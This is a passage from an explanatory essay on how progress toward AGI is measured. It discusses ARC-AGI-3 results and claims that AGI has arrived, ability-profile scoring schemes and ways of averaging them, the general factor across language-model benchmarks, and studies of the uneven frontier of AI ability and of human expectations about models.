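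Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one solved. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) points out that the invented shorthand is lost when a game ends. ARC-AGI-3 measures how fast a system learns within one game, not whether it can build on that learning for months, as an employee would.

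Part of the earlier human lead may have come from visual perception. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes versions of five public games that replace the pictures with short strings of text. In these versions, people no longer had an advantage in the number of steps, although some of the puzzles are spatial and text does not fully capture them.

### Results since September

No higher official score has followed, and the existing one can hardly be beaten. On 28 October, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still reported the September figures.

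Other teams have built harnesses for weaker models. TNW reports that Opus 5 cleared every level using a harness built by Nvidia, and Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a similar result for its own software. In October, *VISTA* (2026) described tests of a visual harness with Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games.

*Schema* (2026) explains that outside researchers generally have access only to those 25 games. The foundation has published a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves, to show that a public score proves little. A harness that helps Opus 5 finish public games may be a real advance, but the result can't be compared with Astra's on games that OpenAI's engineers had never seen.

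### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists at the launch that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He guessed that people would later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. A few days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports both remarks. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* notes that Huang had already said AGI was here when the best models scored below 1%, so Astra's results can't have been what first persuaded him.

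OpenAI's leaders did not agree on how close the company was to AGI. According to Huxiu, when a reporter asked Brockman whether he was formally announcing AGI, he replied that the term was no longer tied to the Microsoft contract and had become more of a spiritual concept. About a week earlier, Sam Altman had said that OpenAI was not quite there but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, estimated that it was 80% of the way there.

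ARC Prize called Astra a major milestone but declined to call it AGI, which it defines as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, while much of what people learn has neither. The foundation does credit Astra with real progress towards AGI, which is what Chollet said in the spring a rapid rise in scores would show. It also says it warned at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, which answers a sceptic who might accuse it of moving the goal. The test has always been better at ruling AGI out than at proving it, because a system that can't learn a simple game as people do lacks an ability they have, but a system that can may still lack many others.

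Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales made a similar point in comments to Information Age. He said the test covers one specific part of intelligence, and that he was very confident people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do that Astra can't.

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition or test. The society, which has its own journal and conference on AGI, compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. These include Turing's imitation game, having a robot make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and ten tasks chosen by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would count eight successes as strong evidence of generality. Many of these tests remain untried on Astra. The society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's game. It also distinguishes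 Astra from the more capable internal model that, according to OpenAI, produced a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The distinction matters because abilities spread over several systems don't make any one of them general.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares definitions of AGI to a destination that blurs as one gets near. When no system came close to learning as efficiently as a person or outperforming people at most paid work, it hardly mattered which of the two someone meant by AGI. The difference matters a great deal now that Astra learns small games with fewer actions than most people. But EconoTimes notes that OpenAI has published no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's own test of office work.

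Huxiu's essay argues that the disagreement proves AGI has not arrived, because a real arrival would end it. If Irving is right, people should expect more disagreement as systems improve, so the disagreement doesn't show whether AGI has arrived.

### Learning or practice

Astra's action count measures the experience it gained inside a game, but not the prior knowledge it started with, which Chollet's formula also includes as P. If OpenAI had trained Astra on thousands of similar games, P would be large and the same score would be much weaker evidence that Astra learns quickly. Keeping the test games private prevents Astra from memorising their levels, but OpenAI could still train it on similar games.

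There is better evidence on this for Opus 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Anthropic has not explained the model's improvement on the benchmark. Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his private collection of interactive puzzle games, and found a much smaller improvement over Opus 4.8 than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

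The first result fits Ning's suspicion that Opus 5 was trained on similar games, because a model that gets the rules right before its first move hasn't learned them by playing. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad game could be an accident, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games while trailing far behind overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved more broadly, though by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. This suggests that both training on similar games and broader improvement contributed to its score.

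Astra's results on other benchmarks don't show whether it has become a much better learner in general. TNW reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis initially rated it level with its predecessor overall, with better results on long knowledge work and worse ones on banking support and scientific programming. A much better general learner might be expected to improve more evenly, but most of these tests measure skills a model already has, and a fast learner can score badly on a subject it hasn't yet studied.

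A direct test would compare two copies of a model, one trained with ARC-like games and one without. If the copy trained without the games did nearly as well, practice on them could not explain the score. Only the developers can afford this experiment, and they have little commercial reason to publish the results.

Outsiders could write a series of new games that gradually depart from the public ones, ending with unfamiliar kinds of rules, and give them to both people and models. If a model had mainly practised the genre, the number of actions it needs should rise steeply as the games become less familiar, while the number people need should rise slowly. Testers could also check whether a model improves as it plays. A system that learns during play should waste many moves exploring at first and fewer on later levels, whereas one that already knew how to play would be efficient from the first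 move.

Practice on enough different games might make a system a better general learner, as Barnett and colleagues hope varied training environments will. Under Chollet's formula, that practice would still count against the system. An employer wouldn't mind the practice if the skill carried over from games to an unfamiliar accounting system.

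## Scoring a system ability by ability

ARC-AGI-3 focuses on one ability, fast learning. Two groups of researchers have proposed schemes that keep AGI as the goal but divide it into ten abilities and score each separately.

### Ten abilities from intelligence tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range and quality of its thinking. Dan Hendrycks works at the Center for AI Safety, and his 32 co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models.

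Hendrycks and colleagues take their ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists developed from a century of research on which test scores correlate in people. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as working memory in the middle, and narrow skills at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes one standard version with 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities such as movement and touch because they want to measure the mind, not its sensors and muscles. Each of their ten abilities is worth up to 10 points, and a system that scores 100 counts as an AGI.

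| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle that falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra, geometry and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a 14-day trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
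| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; don't invent facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Read, calculate and react quickly | 3 | 3 |
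| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4 scored zero on four abilities and GPT-5 on one, long-term memory storage. Neither could summarise the ending of a novel it had read the day before unless someone supplied the text again. Within the other abilities, neither model got any of the four points for avoiding invented facts, and GPT-5 got none for working out an unstated card-sorting rule from feedback alone. The best systems would probably score above zero on that task now, since GPT-6 Astra had to discover unstated rules throughout ARC-AGI-3.

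Users can work around some of these weaknesses. A programmer can put a whole project into the model's context in place of a memory, and a search engine can supply facts the model doesn't recall reliably. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they make a system look more general than it is. They also expect a long context to fail on work that takes weeks.

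Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks but no fixed set of questions. Testers can switch to better questions as these become available, which makes it harder for a developer to train for the test, but two testers may give the same model different totals. The meaning of 100 points is also unclear. They describe someone who has mastered all ten areas, a standard that many people with a university degree might not meet.

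### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Ryan Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, criticises earlier schemes, including this one, for lacking good comparisons with people. It proposes its own list of ten faculties, eight of them basic: perception, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, generation (producing text, speech or actions), metacognition (knowing what one knows and noticing one's own mistakes) and executive functions (planning, resisting impulses and switching strategy). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

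Testing has three stages. First, the system does many private tasks for each faculty, in varied formats, and an independent group checks the tasks and results. Next, a large sample of adults does the same tasks under the same conditions. The sample should represent the population, except that everyone in it has finished secondary school. Finally, the testers calculate what percentage of the sample the system beats on each faculty.

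The result is a profile of ten percentiles with no overall score. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the median on any faculty will probably struggle with some real work, and that one above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many settings. Few people would be above the median on all ten. The share would be one in 1,024 if the faculties were unrelated (½^10), and one in eleven if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve.

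The paper profiles only imaginary systems because several faculties lack good tests. In March 2026 Google announced a contest for new tests of the five faculties with the biggest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The prizes totalled $200,000, with results due on 1 June.

The two schemes also treat tools differently. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what customers use and outsiders often can't separate its parts. They acknowledge that a history test no longer measures what a system remembers if the system can search the internet. At a minimum, they require that people get the same tools. This makes the comparison fair, but the test then measures how well people and systems search.

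### Ninety per cent or zero

Suppose a system gets full marks for nine abilities and nothing for long-term memory. The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, is

(9 × 100 + 0) / 10 = 90%

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root:

(100 × 100 × … × 100 × 0)^(1/10) = 0%

Hendrycks and colleagues use the first method, but they discuss this case. They warn that such a system would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total.

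Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets brilliance at mathematics make up for having no memory. He uses a family of means with an adjustable number p:

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s_n are the scores on n abilities. Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest score as p goes to minus infinity. Fourati averages the results from p = −1 to p = 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

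The geometric mean has the opposite fault from the ordinary average, because it is too sensitive to small changes near zero. If the system with amnesia improves from 0% to 1% on memory, its geometric mean jumps from 0% to 63%, although it still remembers almost nothing. To avoid multiplying by zero, Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Using a thousandth instead would give about 31%. He also points out that his 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, between 10% and 18%, but there is no particular reason to expect percentages from tests with different scales to agree.

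No value of p suits every job. A system that translates single documents doesn't need to remember them afterwards, but an assistant that forgets its employer's instructions overnight is a poor one, no matter how good it is at calculus.

Equal weights cause a similar problem, because each ability's weight depends on how finely the list is divided. Older versions of CHC treat storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had done the same and averaged the two scores, GPT-5 would have scored 61% instead of 57%. Google DeepMind doesn't count speed as a faculty, because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections. Removing it would give GPT-5 60%. A third scheme based on CHC, in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), gives half the total weight to sensing and moving, so a system with perfect reasoning and no body could score only 50%.

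Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose equal weights to favour breadth, and accept that other weights could be reasonable. Using other weights changes GPT-5's score much less than it would change a judgement of whether GPT-5 can do a particular job. A single total is still useful for tracking progress if the scoring rules stay fixed, and GPT-5 would remain well ahead of GPT-4 under most weightings.

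### Human categories for machines

Both schemes borrow their categories from research on people, who share a brain design that AI systems lack. Some AI abilities have no human equivalent. For example, a language model takes in text without seeing or hearing it, and a self-driving car can measure distances with lasers. Burnell and colleagues expect to revise their list as more such abilities appear.

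Human tests can also measure something different when a machine takes them. A psychologist asks a child where Mary will look for her hidden chocolate to find out whether the child understands what Mary believes. A model may have read hundreds of versions of this puzzle, so it could answer correctly without that understanding. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions and using new ones, which helps against memorised answers but less against practice with the same type of question.

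A less obvious problem is that psychologists found the categories by studying which abilities vary together among people, so an ability that everyone in a sample has equally can't show up in the correlations. Nearly all adults remember where they work, so intelligence tests seldom include that question. An AI system might fail at such things, and tests that psychologists designed to tell one adult from another might not reveal the failure.

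The strongest reply is that the categories are older than the argument about AI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues with fixing its structure in advance, so a developer can't redefine AGI as whatever its newest model does well. But it distinguishes this structure from the tests and weights, which people chose later with AI in mind. It also points out that covering ten areas shows breadth but doesn't establish that a system can handle new conditions. Human categories also suit the question of whether a machine has reached human level, though they are a weaker guide to everything else it might do.

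### Spearman's general factor

Scoring ten abilities separately makes most sense if they are at least partly independent. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman found that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, even ones as different as classics and mathematics. He suggested that all the tests drew on one underlying quantity, which he called *g*, for general intelligence.

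Factor analysis is the method that grew out of this idea. The researcher starts with a table of correlations between every pair of tests, where 1 means that two scores rise together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. The researcher then looks for a small number of hidden quantities, or factors, that would produce those correlations. With a single factor, a person's standardised score on test i is

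x_i = a_i × g + e_i

where a_i, the "loading", is how strongly the test depends on g, and e_i is whatever is specific to that test. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. For example, a vocabulary test with a loading of 0.8 and a puzzle test with a loading of 0.6 should correlate at 0.48. If one factor can't reproduce the table, the researcher adds a second, such as skill with spatial problems.

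A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much of the variation as possible. If k tests all correlate with each other at r, this first component captures

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

of the total. Ten tests with correlations of 0.5 give 55%, and ten unrelated tests give 10%. In people, the first component typically captures 40% to 60%, according to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. He also cites findings that different sets of tests yield almost the same g, and that g predicts performance at school and work.

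None of this proves that g exists in the brain. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations could arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small, unrelated processes and each test uses a random half of them. Any two tests then share about 250 of their 500 processes, so they correlate at about 0.5, and the first component of ten tests captures 55% of the variance, as in real data. Other psychologists think abilities start out separate and help each other grow, as when a child who reads well learns more history. Krakauer distinguishes the statistical g, which is well established, from g as a cause, which remains disputed.

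### One factor in language models

Researchers can run the same analysis on AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two early studies. In one, from 2023, Ryan Burnell, who later led the Google DeepMind framework, and his colleagues analysed 29 models on HELM, a collection of benchmarks from Stanford. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They found three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling, and concluded that a single general factor did not fit as well.

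A year later David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a strong general factor in 591 models. They preferred to call it "achievement" because it looked more like accumulated knowledge than fresh reasoning. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) found that three components captured about 97% of the variation among roughly 100 public models. Within each model family, these components rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used for training.

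Developers have since replaced most of those models, but later analyses also find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used results that Artificial Analysis collected for 156 models. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, 19 of which had results on all five of his main benchmarks.

| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variation captured |
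|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | Tasks from HELM | Most of it, with three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 | 66%, general factor |
| Ruan and colleagues, 2024 | About 100 | Standard public benchmarks | About 80%, first component |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75%, one factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90%, first component |

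The percentages come from different methods and tests, so the rise down the table isn't a trend.

Epoch AI, the institute behind FrontierMath, uses this regularity to put models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that a model with capability C will score

1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

on a benchmark of difficulty D, where a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Epoch estimates all three quantities together from a large table of results. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a is 0.1. A model at 150, where Epoch placed GPT-5, should score about 73%, and a model at 130 should score about 27%.

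The main benefit is that Epoch can compare two models that didn't take the same test. If an old model and a middle one took an easy benchmark, and the middle one and a new model took a hard one, Epoch can compare the old and new models through the middle one. It can therefore follow progress over several years, even though the best models soon get nearly everything right on any one benchmark.

But the formula gives each model a single capability score, so the index can't show that one model is better at programming and another at pictures. When Epoch looked for further patterns in late 2025, it found that Anthropic's Claude models tended to be stronger on tasks that require acting over many steps than on vision and mathematics. The index also covers only what benchmarks test, so a model's inability to remember the previous week doesn't lower its score unless a benchmark tests that kind of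 memory.

### Why models' scores rise together

Cars built in 2020 have better brakes, fuel economy and radios than cars built in 1960. Across cars built between those years, the three would correlate strongly, and factor analysis would yield a "general car quality" factor. But fitting a better radio doesn't shorten a car's stopping distance. The three improved together because engineers worked on all of them for sixty years.

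Language models have improved in a similar way. Suppose a model's score on each test is the sum of a part that depends on its release date and a part that depends on its specific skill, and that the specific skills are unrelated. If the first part has variance T and the second has variance S, two tests correlate at

T / (T + S)

When T is nine times S, the correlation is 0.9 and the first component of five tests accounts for 92% of the variation. This is close to Krakauer's result, even though no skill affects any other.

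Model size has a similar effect to release date. A developer who trains a larger model on more text usually improves its history, grammar and arithmetic at once, and Hendrycks and colleagues note research linking many capabilities closely to the computing power used in training. Companies also train on much of the same internet text and try to raise their scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Each of these would raise the correlations even if no single ability caused all the scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* offers a further explanation, that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

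*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) claims that any general factor in models has nothing in common with human g. It presents this as a theorem, but the formula only lists four supposed causes of the factor in models, such as correlations in the training data. The claim is too strong, because some explanations of human g might also apply to models. For instance, Thomson's shared processes resemble parameters that a network uses for many tasks.

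Krakauer tried to reduce the effect of time by analysing shorter periods separately, using four benchmarks. The first component captured 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the following months, and 64% among four released after September 2024, when specialised reasoning models appeared. He interprets the fall as a sign of growing specialisation. Four models are far too few to establish this, as he acknowledges. With four models and four tests, the first component must capture at least a third of the variation even if the scores are random, and will usually capture much more.

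Correlations across models also can't reveal a weakness that all the models share. If every model scores zero on long-term memory, the scores don't vary, so that test drops out of the analysis. A strong general factor, which describes how models differ from one another, is therefore compatible with the uneven profile that Hendrycks and colleagues found when they compared GPT-5 with people.

Transfer experiments, in which researchers improve one ability and test whether others improve too, can distinguish between these explanations better than more correlations can. The reinforcement learning experiments found transfer between some fields but not others, which suggests that today's models have neither a single ability nor ten independent ones.

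### Matching abilities to jobs

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) use ability profiles to help employers choose what to automate. They compare a model to a high jumper. Knowing that an athlete cleared 85% of her jumps is little help in predicting her next attempt unless one also knows how high the bar was. If she reliably clears two metres and the bar is at three, she will fail.

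The researchers, mostly at the University of Cambridge, listed 18 capabilities that ordinary work requires. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, then rated about 19,500 benchmark questions on how much of each capability they demanded, from 0 to 5. A statistical model compares these ratings with the questions that an AI system got right and estimates the level of demand the system can meet on each capability.

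The two raters disagreed so much about attention and prospective memory (remembering to do something later) that the team dropped both capabilities. The team merged the remaining 16 into eight because questions that required one often required another. This is the problem of the general factor again, but in the questions. If every question that needs planning also needs reasoning, we can't distinguish the two abilities from any pattern of right and wrong answers.

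The team profiled three Google models and three small or older OpenAI models. All six had similar profiles, and their scores differed more between capabilities than between systems. They were best at factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest at planning actions, reasoning about how to use things, and keeping track of objects that are out of sight. Gemini 3.1 Pro stood out mainly for planning.

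To find out what jobs require, the researchers surveyed employees in six fields, from warehouses to customer service, and kept 410 responses. Each employee picked the five most important activities in their job. For each activity, the employee designed a "robot helper" by dividing 100 points among the five capabilities it would need most. Planning, factual knowledge, working memory, language and knowing how to carry out procedures got the most points in nearly every activity. Social skills also scored high for work with people, and spotting patterns also scored high for analytical work.

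A system's suitability for an activity is calculated with a weighted version of Fourati's formula, using the employees' points as weights. Prunty and colleagues use the geometric mean, and an invented example shows how much the result depends on that choice. In the example, an activity has a weight of 0.6 for planning and 0.4 for language. System A has a level of 2 in planning and 50 in language, and System B has 10 in both.

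| | System A | System B | More suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted arithmetic mean | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 50 = 21.2 | 10 | A |
| Weighted geometric mean | 2^0.6 × 50^0.4 ≈ 7.2 | 10 | B |

If the activity is arranging deliveries, B is probably the better choice, because fluent language won't make up for a bad plan. But some weaknesses are easy to make up for, as when someone who forgets appointments writes them down. The team therefore treats p as an assumption about the work that an employer can change.

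The scores rank candidates and don't give a probability of success. An activity's weights record how important an ability such as planning is, but not how much of it the job requires, so the best-ranked system may still be unable to do the work. The method recovered the known abilities of 20 simulated systems, but the team had generated those systems' answers with the same model it used to analyse them. The test therefore confirms that the calculations work and doesn't show whether real systems behave as the model assumes on real tasks. Prunty and colleagues compare the method to an aptitude test, which can help an employer draw up a shortlist but doesn't replace a trial period.

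### Abilities that tests miss

A profile can include only abilities that somebody has managed to test. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue that some of the most important human abilities leave few traces in the data that developers use for training and testing. They name metacognition, cognitive flexibility, lifelong learning, social and common-sense reasoning, emotional intelligence, and abductive reasoning (coming up with a new explanation for what one observes). A finished essay on the internet, for example, doesn't record the moment its author realised that the first draft was wrong.

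The researchers had GPT-5.2 sort the 37 benchmarks that accompanied the launches of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro by the hardest kind of ability each one tested. Almost all tested abilities on which AI had already made partial progress, such as planning and logic. The clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2 and a simulated customer-service test. They repeated the sorting 50 times to check that it was stable, but this would not reveal a mistake the model made every time.

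They also asked three leading models for a web page with three chess puzzles, each solvable in one move. The models wrote competent code for a board with draggable pieces, but often produced impossible positions, for example with a king already in check from the side about to move. The program had already loaded a chess library that could have caught the error. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, kept making the same kind of mistake even after repeated feedback. Mineault and colleagues regard this as a failure of metacognition, since a person who is bad at inventing chess positions would learn to check them. They expect later models to solve this particular task.

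Their analysis of long tasks is harder to dismiss as one odd example. If a model has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake each minute, as in LeCun's formula, then a model that succeeds 80% of the time on one-hour tasks will succeed half the time on tasks of about three hours. In METR's data, the equivalent figure is about five hours for models since GPT-4 and about 25 hours for people. The length of task that models complete half the time grew 240-fold between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview, but the curve of success rate against task length hardly changed shape. Models came to make fewer mistakes per step without becoming much better at recovering from them. The human figure is rough because it comes from a curve fitted to only two points, and people also fail long tasks because they get bored or give up.

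Mineault and colleagues want to record how people think as well as what they produce. They propose fitting psychological models to large behavioural experiments, tracking eye movements, asking people to think aloud, and recording brain activity during complex tasks. Developers could then train AI on this data. Mineault and colleagues suggest starting with about 500 hours of brain recordings, but they leave open whether this would benefit AI.

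Recordings of human thought may not be necessary, even if the diagnosis is right. AlphaProof learned to find proofs by practising against a checker, and a developer could likewise reward a model for catching its own mistakes. *Cognitive Dark Matter* also cites the ARC tests as evidence that people adapt to new rules far better than models. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, published a month after the paper's August version, weaken that evidence.

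Some of the missing tests would be easy to run. To measure one part of metacognition, a tester can have a model estimate its chance of success before each task in any existing benchmark. If the estimates are accurate, the model will succeed on about 90 of every 100 tasks it rates at 90%. Lifelong learning is much harder to test, because someone has to work with the same system for months and check what it has retained.

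## The consultants' experiment and the uneven frontier of AI ability

An ability profile can help an employer decide what to automate, but most people who use AI at work have no profile and have to guess what it can do. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 758 management consultants that measured how much AI helped them with work it could do and how much it misled them on work it couldn't. The researchers designed the experiment with Boston Consulting Group (BCG), the consultants' employer.

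Each consultant first did a task without AI, which gave the researchers a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to continue without AI, to get GPT-4, or to get GPT-4 along with videos and documents on writing good prompts.

About half of the consultants (385) had to develop a new shoe for a neglected market. The job had 18 parts, such as proposing ten ideas, dividing the market into groups of customers and writing a press release. The other 373 had to tell a company which of its brands could grow most. They had notes from interviews with company insiders and a spreadsheet of financial data. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. The researchers had tried both jobs on GPT-4 beforehand and adjusted them until it did well on the shoe job and badly on the brand job.

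| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompt training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: quality of the work, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe: parts completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe: time to reach the last part | 84 min | 61 min | 65 min |
| Brands: correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brands: time taken | 38 min | 31 min | 26 min |
| Brands: how coherent and persuasive, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

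On the shoe task, consultants with AI worked faster and produced better work, and those who had done worst on the baseline task gained most. On the brand task, consultants with AI were right 19 percentage points less often on average, giving nearly a quarter fewer correct answers than those without it. Those with prompt training did worst. The training may have encouraged them to rely on GPT-4, though the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

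The last row of the table is the most worrying. The graders, who didn't know which brand was right, judged how well each consultant argued, and AI raised the scores of wrong recommendations as well as right ones. A client reading a mistaken report would have found it more convincing if the consultant had used AI.

Graders with experience in footwear design marked the work on the shoe again and found gains of 36% and 39%, even larger than those the business students had found when they first graded it. This makes it less likely that the students were just impressed by fluent writing. When design graders judged only the creativity of single shoe ideas, the gains were only 12% and 14%.

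The brand case shows that skilled people can lose accuracy on familiar work even when they are free to ignore the AI's advice. The researchers chose this single task because GPT-4 got it wrong, so the result can't show how often AI misleads people.

### After GPT-4

The journal version of the study appeared in 2026 but uses the original data from GPT-4 as it was in April 2023. Dell'Acqua and colleagues write that any task may move within AI's reach when a new model comes out. Current models do far better on office work, as GDPval scores show, and one might well read the interview notes properly and pick the right brand. The 60% in the table would then be out of date. But a researcher could look for another case that the new model gets wrong, and an employer needs to know how hard such cases are to find and how much they resemble ordinary work.

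Other experiments had mixed results on who benefits. In customer support, AI helped the less skilled workers and made little difference to the best ones. In law school exams, weak students gained a lot and strong students did worse. Among small business owners in Kenya, the successful ones did better with AI's advice and the struggling ones did worse by following it. The support and business results may differ because a business owner has to judge which advice suits the business, while a support worker can often pass on a good answer as it stands.

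Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier". Among tasks that people find equally hard, some fall inside the frontier and some outside, with no obvious pattern. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, used the term "jagged intelligence" for systems that do some things extremely well and fail badly at others. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later spoke of "artificial jagged intelligence", or AJI.

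The Indian Express gave a popular example in April 2026. Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk. A few months earlier, AI systems had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### Reasoning from one success to the next

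Someone who can solve Olympiad problems will almost certainly remember to bring the car. Karpathy pointed out that people's knowledge and problem-solving skills are highly correlated and grow together from birth to adulthood. Spearman inferred his general factor from this pattern, which also makes it fairly safe to guess one of a person's abilities from another. If two abilities have a correlation of 0.7, someone two standard deviations above average at one will typically be 1.4 above average at the other.

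Language models' scores on different subjects also correlate strongly when the models are compared with each other, so a model that beats other models at algebra will probably beat them at history too. But a model that beats people at algebra may not beat them at history.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied how people make such guesses about AI. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 kinds of test, from law to logic puzzles.

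People responded to the model's answers in ways that would be sensible if the answers had come from a person. For most random pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change their estimate of how the model would do on the other. A correct answer about a television comedy, for example, would not affect what they expected of the model in arithmetic. When estimates did change, a small language model, BERT, could partly predict the changes from the text of the questions. Wrong answers changed people's estimates more often than right ones. For example, people would doubt a model's chemistry if it got a colour wrong, but wouldn't trust its chemistry more if it got the colour right.

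The habit can make a better model less useful. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who tries the first model gives it only arithmetic, and every answer is right. A user who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem trusts it with all three subjects. If the work is divided equally among them, a third of the answers are wrong.

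To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues used BERT's predictions to estimate what people would expect of eight of them. If b is the probability that people give to a correct answer, a question adds b to the model's score when the answer is right and

α × (1 − b)

when the answer is wrong. The researchers then divide the total by the highest total possible. A cautious user corresponds to a large α. For someone who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure of it, α is 99. At that setting GPT-4 came last of the eight, with 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, came first, with 0.392. For a user who needs only 50% confidence, GPT-4 came first and Alpaca last.

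The reversal is real but small. When α is 99, wrong answers determine nearly the whole score, so a score of about 0.38 means that people gave a model roughly a 60% chance of being right on the questions it got wrong. This was true of all eight models. The score is also divided by the highest possible total, so GPT-4 gets almost no credit for making fewer mistakes than Alpaca. The result supports the claim that people were slightly worse at foreseeing GPT-4's mistakes, but it doesn't show that they would encounter more mistakes by using it.

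The participants judged an unnamed model from a single answer, whereas people who use a model every day presumably learn some of its weaknesses. Vafa and colleagues expect people's guesses to change as they get to know the technology. But each new model has different weaknesses, so some of that experience goes out of date.

### How a good average misleads

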